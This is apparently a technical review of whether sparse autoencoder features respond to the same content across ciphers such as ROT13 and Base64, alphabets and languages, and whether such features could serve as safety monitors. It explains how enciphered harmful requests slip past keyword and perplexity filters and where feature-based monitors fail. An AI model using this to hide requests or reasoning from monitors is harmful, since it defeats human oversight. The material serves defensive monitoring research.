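# Sparse autoencoder features shared across ciphers, scripts and formats, and their use as safety monitors

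## Background on sparse autoencoders and encoded text

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model. It has a very large number of units but uses only a few at a time to reconstruct that activity. Many units respond to something a person can name, such as apostrophes or legal citations. A feature is a unit together with the direction it represents in the model's internal space, and an SAE's dictionary is the full set of features it learns.

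Language models can also work with text that most people cannot read at sight. ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping around at the end. Base64 rewrites any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Both are encodings, which are reversible rules for rewriting text without changing its meaning. This use of "encoding" is unrelated to the encoder in an SAE. Looser changes of presentation, such as a paraphrase, a translation or a drawing made of characters, are changes of format.

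Sparse autoencoders and encoded text are both relevant to safety monitoring. A monitor is any automatic check that flags a model's inputs, outputs or activations. People have used ciphers to get harmful requests past such checks. If a feature inside the model responds to harmful content however it is written, a monitor could check that feature without decoding the text.

### From text to activations

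A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary, and the language model receives their index numbers instead of letters. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes the usual method, byte-pair encoding. The tokenizer's training program splits a large corpus into single bytes, then repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. The tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order to new text, so the same text always gives the same tokens. Common English words end up as single tokens, while strings that were rare in the corpus stay split into several.

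The model, a transformer, then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. In Pythia-70M, a small research model, the vector has 512 entries. This vector starts the token's residual stream, a running total that passes through every layer. Each layer adds to it twice. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a second component, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each position separately. Writing h for the vector at one position and l for the layer:

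h_l = h_(l−1) + attention_l + MLP_l

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. The intermediate vectors are the model's activations. Researchers can attach an SAE at several points. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, covers the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in every layer.

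The initial vectors depend only on the tokens, so those for a sentence and its Base64 version have almost nothing in common. The model's layers compute any similarity that appears later.

### One sentence in four versions

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses "Fgnl urer!", which decodes to "Stay here!", as an example of ROT13. The table adds a Base64 version and a letter-for-letter transliteration into Greek. The token splits are illustrative, since the real ones depend on each tokenizer's vocabulary.

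| Version | Text | Bytes | Possible token split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | Stay here! | 10 | Stay / here / ! |
| ROT13 | Fgnl urer! | 10 | F / gn / l / ur / er / ! |
| Base64 | U3RheSBoZXJlIQ== | 16 | U / 3 / Rh / eS / Bo / ZX / Jl / IQ / == |
| Greek letters | Σταυ ηερε! | 18 | Σ / τα / υ / η / ε / ρε / ! |

Encoding text does increase its token count. Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, ran plain and enciphered texts through a GPT-4 tokenizer and counted on average about 96 tokens for plain text, 238 for a Caesar cipher with a shift of three (ROT13 is also a Caesar cipher) and 661 for Morse code. For transliteration, the increase depends on the script. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) compares three tokenizers and finds that two of them have no tokens for Lao or Burmese characters,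 so they split every character in those scripts into raw bytes.

A filter that searches for the phrase "stay here" catches the first row of the table and misses the other three. Its maintainers could add the Base64 forms to the search, but Base64 encodes every three bytes as four characters, so the string for a word depends on the word's position in the text. The word "here" becomes "aGVyZQ==" on its own, but in the example sentence its letters are spread over "BoZXJl". A better filter would try to decode the text first, but this works only for encodings its maintainers anticipated.

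The other surface approach is to flag text that looks strange. Maskey and colleagues note that perplexity filters, which flag text to which a language model assigns a low probability, stop most ciphers but miss Morse code. When such a filter does detect a cipher, it gives no information about the content, so it would also block the harmless hints that members of puzzle forums post in ROT13 to help others avoid spoilers.

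The model itself is often better placed to read encoded text. GPT-4 processes text as tokens rather than letters, but McCoy and colleagues found that it could spell 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words, so it had information about the letters inside its tokens. Decoding ability varies a lot by cipher. Among the 2024 models that Maskey and colleagues tested without worked examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered 98% of the Caesar texts exactly and GPT-4o recovered 66%. Every model scored zero on AES, a modern encryption standard. Newer models presumably do better on Caesar texts, but without the key a model can't recover any meaning from AES text, so no feature could respond to that meaning.

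### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE takes one activation vector x and does two things with it:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. For each feature, it computes a weighted sum of the entries of x, using one row of the matrix W_enc as the weights. It then adds b_enc and applies σ, which sets values that are too low to zero. In the original design, σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result z has one entry per feature, nearly all of them zero, and a feature "fires" when its entry is above zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies the direction of each feature that fires by the feature's value in z, then adds these up to get x̂, an approximation of x.

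Training adjusts the matrices to make this loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The L1 norm ‖z‖₁, which is the sum of the feature values, penalizes feature activity, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. With λ at zero, the SAE could use hundreds of features for every token, and none of them would need to have a particular meaning.

The dictionary is much wider than the activation vector because of a hypothesis called superposition. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that a space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but a model may need to represent far more concepts. It can do so by letting directions overlap, provided that few of the concepts occur together. On a flat sheet, for example, only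 two arrows can be at right angles, but three arrows 120 degrees apart interfere little if only one is in use at a time. To recover the concepts, the SAE needs more units than the vector has entries. Cunningham and colleagues used twice as many in some of their dictionaries. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries have from about 16,000 to a million features, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million on GPT-4.

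The L1 penalty increases with the size of each value as well as with the number of active features, so it pushes all values down and makes the SAE's reconstruction of its input less accurate, as *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out. Two later designs avoid this. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero, without a penalty. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. Its penalty depends only on the number of active features.

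None of these losses contains a term for meaning or requires "Stay here!" and its Base64 form, "U3RheSBoZXJlIQ==", to receive the same features. An SAE may learn one feature for both or a separate feature for each, depending on which gives the lower loss. The training text also matters. McDougall and colleagues trained their SAEs on activations from text distributed like Gemma's own pretraining data, so encoded text was only about as common in SAE training as in that data.

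An SAE's reconstruction also always loses some information. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their 16-million-feature SAE, GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. So the SAE may have no feature for a harmful request that the model represents well.

### Pooling over tokens

An SAE produces a separate z for every token, but a monitor has to evaluate a whole message, so it needs a way to combine them, called pooling. Choosing a pooling method is difficult for encoded text because versions of the same message differ in length and their tokens do not line up.

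Suppose a feature fires on only one token, with a value of 6. Its average is 2 over the three tokens of "Stay here!" but 0.67 over the nine tokens of the Base64 version. A monitor with a threshold of 1 would flag the plain text and miss the Base64, even though the feature peaks at 6 in both. Using the maximum instead of the average avoids this dilution, but a longer text has more chances of a stray activation.

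Another option is to use only the last token, since attention can gather information from the whole text by that point. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) does this for Serbian, which has two alphabets that share no tokens in the Gemma tokenizer. It runs the model on the tokenized sentence, passes the activation at the final position through the SAE and lists the features above a threshold. A larger follow-up, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), also tried averaging. The main ordering of results stayed the same, but only the last-token version cleanly separated matched sentences from unrelated ones. This is decent support for using the last token on short natural sentences, but it doesn't settle whether to use it on Base64, where the last token may be only "==" padding.

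### Shared features, surface features and their labels

A shared feature fires on the same content in two or more encodings or formats, while a surface feature fires on how a text is written, such as in Cyrillic letters or Base64. Researchers have found Base64 features in real models. Distinguishing shared features from surface features requires a control, because a feature that fires on everything also fires on both versions of a sentence. A feature is only usefully shared if it does not fire on unrelated content in the same two encodings.

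An SAE learns its features without labels, so researchers have to name them afterwards. Because there are thousands or millions of features, they use a language model to do this. In the procedure that Cunningham and colleagues used, a language model reads samples of text on which the feature fires and writes a short description, called the auto-interpretation label. The model then predicts from the description alone how strongly the feature fires on other samples, and the label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. The scores are often modest. The label "legal terms and court case references" for one early feature scored 0.19, and the label for another, words beginning with "w", scored 0.55.

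Labels also tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation covering every "stop" still scored well. Karne raises the version of this problem that matters most here. A researcher may well put a feature labelled "violent content" in a monitor, but if the texts behind the label were nearly all English, the label doesn't show that nobody has checked the feature in any other form.

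A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, w·x + b, whose weights researchers fit on examples already labeled as, say, harmful or harmless. Unlike with an SAE, researchers train a probe to detect a property they chose in advance. The probe may also pick up other differences between the two groups of examples, and if all the examples are in plain English, the fitting doesn't test it on any other kind of text. The two methods can be combined. Gao and colleagues fitted a small probe to each SAE feature individually on 61 classification tasks and recorded which feature did best on each task.

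### How to score a feature

A test set might contain 20 harmful requests and 200 harmless texts, all in Base64. If a feature fires on 14 of the harmful requests, it misses 6, so its miss rate is 6/20, or 30%. If it fires on 4 of the harmless texts, its false positive rate is 4/200, or 2%.

The harmless texts have to be in Base64 too. If they were in plain English, a surface feature that only detects Base64 would separate the two sets perfectly, firing on all 20 harmful requests and none of the harmless texts. With harmless texts in Base64, its false positive rate would be 100%.

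Karne counts misses slightly differently, over pairs of one feature and one sentence. A pair counts only if the feature fires on both the English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. The miss rate for Serbian, for example, is the share of those pairs in which the feature does not fire on the Serbian version. This measures how well a feature that fires in both English and Russian carries over to another version of the sentence, which is a narrower question than how much harmful content a monitor would miss.

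Unlike these two rates, AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. If three harmful texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two harmless texts score 0.5 and 0.2, the harmful text scores higher in five of the six possible harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

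A monitor can have a high AUC and still miss every harmful text. If every harmful Base64 text scores 0.3 and every harmless one scores 0.1, the AUC on Base64 is a perfect 1.0. But an operator who chose a threshold of 0.5 using plain English texts would catch none of the harmful Base64 texts.

Jaccard overlap is the number of features active on both of two texts divided by the number active on at least one. If 12 features are active on the plain text, 15 on the encoded text and 9 on both, then 18 are active on at least one, and the overlap is 9/18, or 0.5. This figure is only meaningful when compared with the overlap between unrelated texts, which is above zero partly because some features fire almost regardless of content. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that under 0.06% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 fire on more than a tenth of all tokens. Even when the overlap is high, the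 particular feature a monitor depends on may be active on the plain text but not on the encoded text.

### The question for the evidence

To monitor encoded text, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature that fires on harmful content in plain text must also fire on the same content when it is encoded. It must not fire on harmless text in the same encoding, at a threshold the operator fixed in advance. Nobody appears to have published the direct test, which would train an SAE on matched plain and ciphered text and then try it as a monitor. The available evidence comes from work on parts of the problem: the theory of SAE training, comparisons across alphabets and languages, observations inside models as they process encoded text, and tests of other kinds of monitor.

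## Whether training favours shared features or one feature per encoding

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns either one feature for all encodings of a concept or a separate feature for each, depending on which gives the lower training loss. A small invented example, with figures that are calculated rather than measured, shows how the losses compare.

### Two dictionaries for one pair of texts

Suppose a model reads the same sentence in plain text and in a cipher, and one layer produces these activations:

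plain text: c + p

cipher text: c + r

The vector c represents the content, p represents "this is plain text" and r represents "this is ciphered". All three have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

Dictionary A has three features, with directions c, p and r. The feature for c is shared. Two of the three features fire on each text, each with a value of 1, so the L1 penalty is 2 per text.

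Dictionary B has one feature per combination, (c + p)/√2 and (c + r)/√2. Dividing by √2 gives each direction a length of 1. SAE training usually fixes this length, since otherwise the SAE could lower its L1 penalty without changing its reconstructions, by making every direction longer and every value smaller. One feature fires on each text, with a value of √2, or about 1.41, and neither feature is shared between encodings.

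Both dictionaries reconstruct both texts exactly, so their training losses differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is lower for B. Newer SAE designs also favour B. A JumpReLU penalty counts two active features for A and one for B, and a TopK SAE limited to one feature per token can reconstruct these texts with B but not with A. A single encoder unit can compute each of B's features by adding the amounts of c and p in the activation and subtracting 1, which gives a result above zero only when both are present.

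Limited dictionary size, by contrast, favours A, which needs fewer features. For 1,000 concepts in 5 encodings, A needs 1,005 features (one per concept and one per encoding) and B needs 5,000. In a dictionary too small for all of B, combination features are most useful for the most common combinations, because each one reduces the loss only when its combination occurs. If one text in 10,000 is in Base64 and one in 1,000 of those mentions a particular concept, the combination occurs once in ten million texts. A dictionary of 16,000 features is unlikely to include a feature for that combination, though one with a million might.

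The example is much simpler than a real activation, which contains many concepts at once. There are therefore far more possible combinations, and B is harder to fit. But the model may represent the content of a ciphered sentence only approximately as c, in which case a separate feature would also reconstruct it more accurately.

### Splitting and absorption

Researchers have observed both kinds of pressure in ordinary text. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Sometimes a single feature in a small SAE splits into two or more features in a larger one, which is called feature splitting. Dictionary B is an example of feature splitting in which each encoding has its own feature.

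Feature absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when a general feature stops firing in some cases because a more specific feature has taken over its direction. For example, one Gemma Scope feature fires on tokens that start with "S" but not on "short". *A is for Absorption* found higher rates of absorption in wider and sparser SAEs.

The same thing can happen to c. Suppose the cipher feature takes over a share δ of the content, so that its direction is δc + r (scaled to length 1) and the feature for c supplies only the remaining 1 − δ. The reconstruction is still exact, and the L1 cost on the cipher text is

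(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

This is 2 when δ is 0, about 1.62 when δ is 0.5 and 1.41 when δ is 1. The penalty keeps falling as δ rises, so nothing in the loss stops absorption before it is complete. At that point the feature for c fires at full strength on plain text and does not fire on the cipher.

This is arguably worse for a monitor than dictionary B, because the feature for c fires on the concept in every English example and so looks general. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) cites recent theory that explains several such effects as properties of the training objective. If that theory is right, longer training with the same loss is unlikely to remove them.

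### Adding a consistency penalty

One remedy is to train on both versions of each text together and add a cost for giving them different feature values. This consistency penalty is μ times the L1 distance between the two codes, z for the plain text and z′ for the cipher text. With a sparsity weight of 1 and exact reconstruction, the loss for the pair is

‖z‖₁ + ‖z′‖₁ + μ‖z − z′‖₁

In dictionary A the two codes are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). They differ by 1 in two places, so the total penalty for the pair is 4 + 2μ. In dictionary B the codes are (√2, 0) and (0, √2), so the total penalty is 2√2 + 2√2μ.

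| Penalty weight μ | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 2.83 | B |
| 1 | 6.00 | 5.66 | B |
| √2 (about 1.41) | 6.83 | 6.83 | equal |
| 2 | 8.00 | 8.49 | A |

A wins once μ exceeds √2. A weak penalty would leave the preference for B in place.

The penalty also raises A's loss because of p and r, which ought to differ between the two texts. Exempting some features from the penalty would let them represent surface information, but both of B's features could then be in the exempt group while the penalized features stay inactive. The penalized parts of the two codes would be identical, all zeros, and B's loss would be 2.83 however large μ is. A's loss is 4 even with p and r exempt, so B's is again lower.

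*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) uses a design that closes this loophole, though its purpose was to find features that follow the topic of a passage instead of individual words. Training encourages 20% of the features to take similar values on neighbouring tokens and leaves the other 80% unconstrained. The constrained features must also reconstruct the activation by themselves, which they could not do if they stayed inactive. The unconstrained features fit what remains. On Gemma 2 2B, probes on the resulting features identified a question's subject much better than probes on ordinary SAE features, with little or no loss in identifying parts of speech.

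To solve the encoding problem, the pairs would have to match plain text with its encoded version instead of matching neighbouring tokens. Two neighbouring tokens in a Base64 message have the same topic, but they are also both Base64, so a feature for Base64 satisfies the constraint as well as a feature for the topic does.

Too strong a penalty causes the opposite failure, in which features become alike by losing information. Suppose the squared error has a weight of 10 and the feature values are free to change. The best value for the feature p on plain text is then

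1 − (1 + μ)/20

This gives 0.95 without a penalty, 0.85 when μ is 2, 0.5 when μ is 9 and zero when μ is 19. A monitor could work without p. But the same formula applies to any content that the model represents for only one of the two texts. If the model cannot read the cipher, the cipher text produces r without c, and a strong penalty reduces the value of c on plain English, where the feature already worked.

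Bhalla and colleagues use a contrastive loss to guard against a related failure, in which features become constant. The loss is lower when matched tokens have similar codes and tokens from different sequences have dissimilar ones, so a feature with the same value everywhere does not reduce it.

### A test on rotated images

Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied the same trade-off with images rotated by quarter turns. An invariant feature, such as "contains a rectangle", has the same value for every rotation of an image. An equivariant feature, such as the direction the rectangle points, changes predictably with the rotation. Erdogan and Lucic note that the sparsest solution uses one SAE feature per rotation for each equivariant feature, which is dictionary B with rotations in place of encodings.

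Their alternative changes what the SAE has to reconstruct. From the activation of any rotated image, it must reconstruct the activation of the unrotated original. Writing ψ for the network's activation, E for the encoder, D for the decoder and gx for a rotated version of an image x, the training loss is the average of

‖ψ(x) − D(E(ψ(gx)))‖²

A separate matrix M converts the result back into the activation of the rotated image, with one multiplication per quarter turn.

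This removes B's advantage in the example above without any consistency penalty. If the target is c + p for both texts, the decoder's constant term can supply p, and a single feature with a value of 1 can supply c. Separate features for each encoding would give the same loss but take up more of the dictionary.

Erdogan and Lucic tested the design on small networks trained to compress synthetic images of four shapes. The matrix M explained 98.7% of the variance in the rotated activations, while a baseline that assumed rotation changes nothing explained 5% in one network and 49% in the other. Rotation therefore changed the activations a lot, but in a simple way. They then fitted probes for 180 yes-or-no questions about the images. The new features did best on whether a shape was present and, as expected, did worse on questions that depended on orientation, which they no longer encoded. Ordinary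 SAEs still had the better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. A one-layer encoder could fail to learn invariance, so they used two layers. A standard SAE encoder may likewise fail to map a cipher and plain English to the same code.

For encoded text, the plain version is an obvious choice of original. The matrix M would be harder to carry over. Applying ROT13 twice returns the original text, just as four quarter turns return the original image, but applying Base64 twice only makes the text longer. These images also had one activation each, while a text has one per token, and nobody has shown that a single matrix relates a language model's plain and ciphered activations. But a monitor could work without M because it needs only the invariant features. At run time it would also need only the ciphered message, unlike some methods that train on pairs.

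### Methods that share a code between two inputs

A crosscoder joins two activations end to end, computes one code from them and reconstructs both from that code. If the two inputs were a plain text and its ciphered version, every feature would belong to both by design, so shared features would be weak evidence that the model treats the two texts alike. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), crosscoders trained on pairs of activations from the research model Pythia-1.4B had no features exclusive to one input when they used a joint sparsity penalty or TopK, even though one pair came from two different layers. A more basic problem with using a crosscoder as a monitor is that its encoder needs both inputs, and someone who sends a ciphered request does not supply the plain version.

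*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced a method that can run on one input and was designed to find concepts common to several vision models. At each training step, it picks one model at random, encodes its activation and uses the resulting code to reconstruct the activations of all the models. If encodings replaced models in this method, the code for a ciphered text would also have to reconstruct the activation for the plain text. But nothing forces the inputs to use the same features, and the evidence suggests that they often do not.

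That evidence comes from *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025), which trained SAEs on two image encoders and one text encoder. For each feature and each encoder, it collected the object labels of the 50 test examples that activated the feature most, then measured how far these sets of labels agreed. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.22 for universal SAEs and 0.80 for the paper's own method, also called SPARC. The method adds up each feature's scores across all the inputs, selects the features with the highest totals and uses that selection for every input. It also has to reconstruct each input from the codes of the others.

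Forced selection had the larger effect on the score, which fell to 0.26 without it but only to 0.73 without the cross-reconstruction loss. It reduced accuracy somewhat, since the variance explained for the text encoder was 73% with forced selection and 87% with separate selection. It also shares the crosscoder's weakness of needing all the inputs, because it adds up scores across them. An encoder that received only the ciphered text would not be forced to select the same features as when the plain text was also present.

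*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) trains on the differences between paired activations, including pairs of words that differ only in language. In the worked example, subtracting one activation from the other cancels the content and leaves r − p, so this method would find surface features rather than shared ones.

Some methods try to improve sharing without paired examples, but the gains seem small. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained one SAE on image patches and text tokens, with an added penalty that made features cover whole regions of an image. Agreement between the features' meanings in images and in text improved by about 3% on average.

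### Matching texts of different lengths

Most of these methods assume either one activation per input or two inputs with the same tokens, but a text and its encoded version usually differ in token count.

One solution is to average a text's activations before the SAE encodes them. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) does this for whole turns of a conversation, because features for concepts often fire at scattered positions, not on neighbouring tokens. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, give the most detailed comparison. They trained several SAEs on Qwen3.5-9B-Base activations from the same billion tokens. In an SAE that encodes the average over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens, 34.8% of randomly sampled features represented a high-level concept, compared with 17.2% in an ordinary token-level SAE. When the researchers removed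 telltale words such as "wait" from reasoning texts, the passage-level SAE found 66% of the places where the plan changed, while the token-level SAEs found under 5%.

These results are encouraging for features that do not depend on particular words, but they all concern changes in wording, not encoding. An average still contains p or r as well as c. Wang and colleagues also trained an SAE to predict the average activation of the next passage in a document from the current one, and vice versa. This favours information the two passages share, but neighbouring passages normally share a script and encoding too.

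Replacing the neighbouring passage with an encoded version of the same passage would fix this, provided training used several encodings. With a single cipher, one feature could respond to plain text and output c + r while another did the reverse, and neither would be shared. If the target's encoding varies at random, the SAE can predict the content but not the encoding, so combination features lose their advantage.

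Instead of averaging, researchers can also treat every token of both versions as a match.

### The closest experiment: six languages

The closest thing to a direct test uses translations. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) had five small models solve 250 school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved in all six languages, which left between 60 and 202. For each of 78 layers across the five models, they trained an ordinary TopK SAE and a second one with a contrastive loss.

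The contrastive loss treats any two activations from the same problem as a match, whatever the language or token position, which avoids having to align tokens. For each activation i, it is

−log(Σ over matches of exp(s) / Σ over all other activations of exp(s))

where s is the cosine similarity between the codes of i and the other activation, divided by 0.1. The division makes the loss very sensitive. A similarity of 0.8 counts about 148 times as much as a similarity of 0.3.

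The extra loss increased sharing where there was room for it. In the two Qwen models, pairs of languages shared between 11% and 62% of their active features under the ordinary SAE, and between 16% and 69% under the new one. In Gemma, sharing was already near 90% and did not change much. The new SAE's reconstruction error was typically 1.5 to 2 times that of the ordinary SAE.

Bogdanov and Huang then tested whether the shared features were interchangeable. They took the features active in two languages, replaced their values in one language with those from the other and let the model continue. If a feature has the same role in both languages, the model's next-token probabilities should barely change, so they measured the change per replaced feature. The contrastive SAE's features changed them less than the ordinary SAE's in 20 of the 24 layers where the ordinary SAE had shared between 15%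 and 60% of its features. The same was true in 18 of the 37 layers below that range and 1 of the 17 above it.

They conclude that contrastive training mainly helps when sharing is already moderate. The layer-by-layer results also fit a simpler explanation, that it helps because of some other property of the Qwen models. In the middle range, all 20 successes come from the two Qwen models and all four failures come from Phi-3-mini. The contrastive SAE did better in all 25 Qwen layers. Gemma accounts for 16 of the 17 layers in the top range. With so few model families, the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

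Another reason for caution is that the most consistently shared features fired on the full stop before the final answer or on the word that introduced it, such as "is" or "ist". A monitor needs features for harmful content, but a high rate of sharing could come largely from features like these. In one Gemma layer, swapping in values from a different mathematics problem disturbed the ordinary SAE's output no more than swapping in values from the same problem, so the SAE's high overlap in that layer was not specific to the content.

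Translations may also be easier than ciphers, since training data contains far more Spanish than ROT13, and the numbers in these problems look the same in every language.

### The missing experiment on ciphers

No published SAE appears to have been trained on matched plain and ciphered text. The closest precedent in name is *Towards Principled Unsupervised Learning* (2015), which trained a pair of linked autoencoders on two collections of text, one with its characters or words scrambled. The autoencoders learned which symbols corresponded, but they failed on English and Spanish books because the method needed the two collections to have almost identical statistics. They were trained on the symbols themselves rather than on a language model's activations, so the result has little bearing on whether an SAE would learn shared features.

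Anyone who ran the missing experiment would have to decide which texts to include. They could adapt the rule used by Bogdanov and Huang, who kept only problems solved in every language, and keep only texts that the model can decode. This could exclude many enciphered texts, since the models that Maskey and colleagues tested often failed to decode ciphers exactly. But exact decoding is a strict requirement, because a model might get several words wrong and still understand that a message is a request for a weapon. A monitor should catch that message too.

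### Training for sharing or selecting shared features

Researchers can instead look for shared features in an SAE that has already been trained. They run matched plain and encoded texts through a public SAE, keep the features that fire on both versions and discard those that also fire on unrelated texts in the same encodings. This takes far less compute than training an SAE, does not worsen reconstruction and gives more direct evidence about the model, because the SAE was not trained to share features across encodings.

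If training has produced something like dictionary B, selection can't find a shared feature because the dictionary doesn't contain one. The researcher could still combine the separate features for a concept in plain text, ROT13 and Base64 and raise an alarm when any of them fires. That would cover those three encodings but not a fourth. A shared feature might respond to a fourth encoding without further work if the model represents the content in the same direction.

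Irrelevant features can also pass the selection test by chance. If each has a 1 in 10,000 probability of passing, a dictionary of a million features will produce about 100 false finds, so the selected features need a second test on new texts. Selection also depends on the dictionary used. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared two SAEs for Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting values. Only 30% of the features in one had a close counterpart in the other, so a shared feature found in one dictionary may be missing from another. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, made dictionaries more consistent across training runs by optimizing the code for each input separately instead of computing it in one encoder pass. This would make a selected feature easier to find again, but it does not make features more consistent across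 encodings.

Selecting features that are already shared seems the better place to start, since it shows how much sharing exists before any training to increase it. Training for sharing makes sense if the selected features miss too many encoded texts that the model can read. The researcher should then leave at least one encoding out of training and test on it. An SAE trained on ROT13 and Base64 could produce matching feature activations for both because it learned each encoding separately, and only a test on a new encoding, such as Morse code, would show whether the sharing extends beyond the encodings used in training.

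## The same sentences in two alphabets and several languages

Researchers can use Serbian to look for shared features in SAEs that weren't trained to have them. Serbian speakers use both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a fixed rule converts text from one to the other without losing information. "Stay here!" is "Остани овде!" in Cyrillic and "Ostani ovde!" in Latin. Three Cyrillic letters become pairs of Latin letters and the rest have one counterpart each, so the rule works much like a substitution cipher such as ROT13. Changing the script changes the tokens but keeps the words, grammar and meaning.

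Few other pairs of texts allow such a clean comparison. Hindi and Urdu are similar languages written in different scripts, but Karne notes that they also differ in vocabulary and that their scripts don't map exactly onto each other. If a feature fires on a Hindi sentence but not on its Urdu version, the cause could be a difference in wording rather than script. A translation into an unrelated language differs even more from the original.

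### Four versions of 300 sentences

In the larger of two Serbian studies, Karne used 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations of news, travel guides and children's books. Each sentence appears in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin. Each version is paired with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length in the same language and script, which makes 3,600 texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the English paraphrases and translated them. Native speakers then corrected the 12 English, 28 Russian and 88 Serbian paraphrases that changed the meaning or sounded unnatural.

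Karne ran the texts through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which features fired at the last token in each of the model's 62 layers, using Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries of 16,384 features. At layer 31, about 22 features fired per text. The table gives the Jaccard overlap (features active on both texts as a share of those active on either), averaged over all layers. The last column converts this overlap into a number of shared features, assuming 22 fire on each text.

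| What differs | Texts compared | Mean overlap | Shared features out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | 0.73 | about 19 |
| Wording | English and its English paraphrase | 0.63 | about 17 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | about 15 |
| Script, language and wording | English and the Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | about 12 |
| All of these and meaning | English and an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | about 5 |

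Changing the alphabet of a Serbian sentence affects the active features less than rephrasing an English sentence. This is encouraging for monitoring encoded text, because changing the alphabet is more like applying a cipher than rephrasing is.

The comparison between English and the Russian paraphrase is the best evidence that the features respond to meaning. The two texts differ in script, language and wording, yet they share about 12 features, compared with about 5 for unrelated sentences. They do still have digits in common, because the paraphrases keep numbers unchanged. The figure for language alone probably overstates how well features transfer between languages, since Serbian and Russian are related.

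Overlap also varies a lot with depth. The overlap between English and the Russian paraphrase drops in the first layer or two, climbs to a peak of 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and then declines. The overlap between the two Serbian scripts stays high until a sharp drop near the output. The overlap between Serbian and Russian starts high and declines through the second half of the model, while rewording has about the same effect at every depth. The late declines may occur because the last layers prepare the next token, which has to be in a particular language and script. Karne considers the evidence for this suggestive but not conclusive. Either way, an operator looking for shared features would do better to start in the middle of the model than near its output.

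Differences in tokenization could have produced some of these results. The Gemma tokenizer uses 1.24 tokens per word for the English sentences, 1.98 for Serbian Latin and 2.26 for Serbian Cyrillic. If the extra splitting reduced overlap, sentences whose two Serbian versions differ most in token count should overlap least. They do, but the difference in token count explains only about 3% of the variation in overlap.

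Karne found the same ordering of script, wording, language and meaning in Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-12B. Llama-3.1-8B, which has a different tokenizer and differently trained SAEs, showed a similar pattern, although the overlap between the Serbian scripts was only 0.48. The ordering also held in dictionaries of 262,000 features for Gemma-3-27B, but overlap was lower throughout. Karne attributes the drop to sparser activation in the wider dictionary. Feature splitting, with a separate feature for each script as in dictionary B, would also lower overlap.

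### Whether a single feature carries over

Karne also tested individual features using the miss rate described earlier, which covers only features that fire on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. The test used layers 16, 31, 40 and 53, the layers with labels on Neuronpedia, a public directory of SAE features. A language model read the labels and removed about a third of them, mostly because they described surface form instead of content.

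The table shows how often the remaining features failed to fire.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

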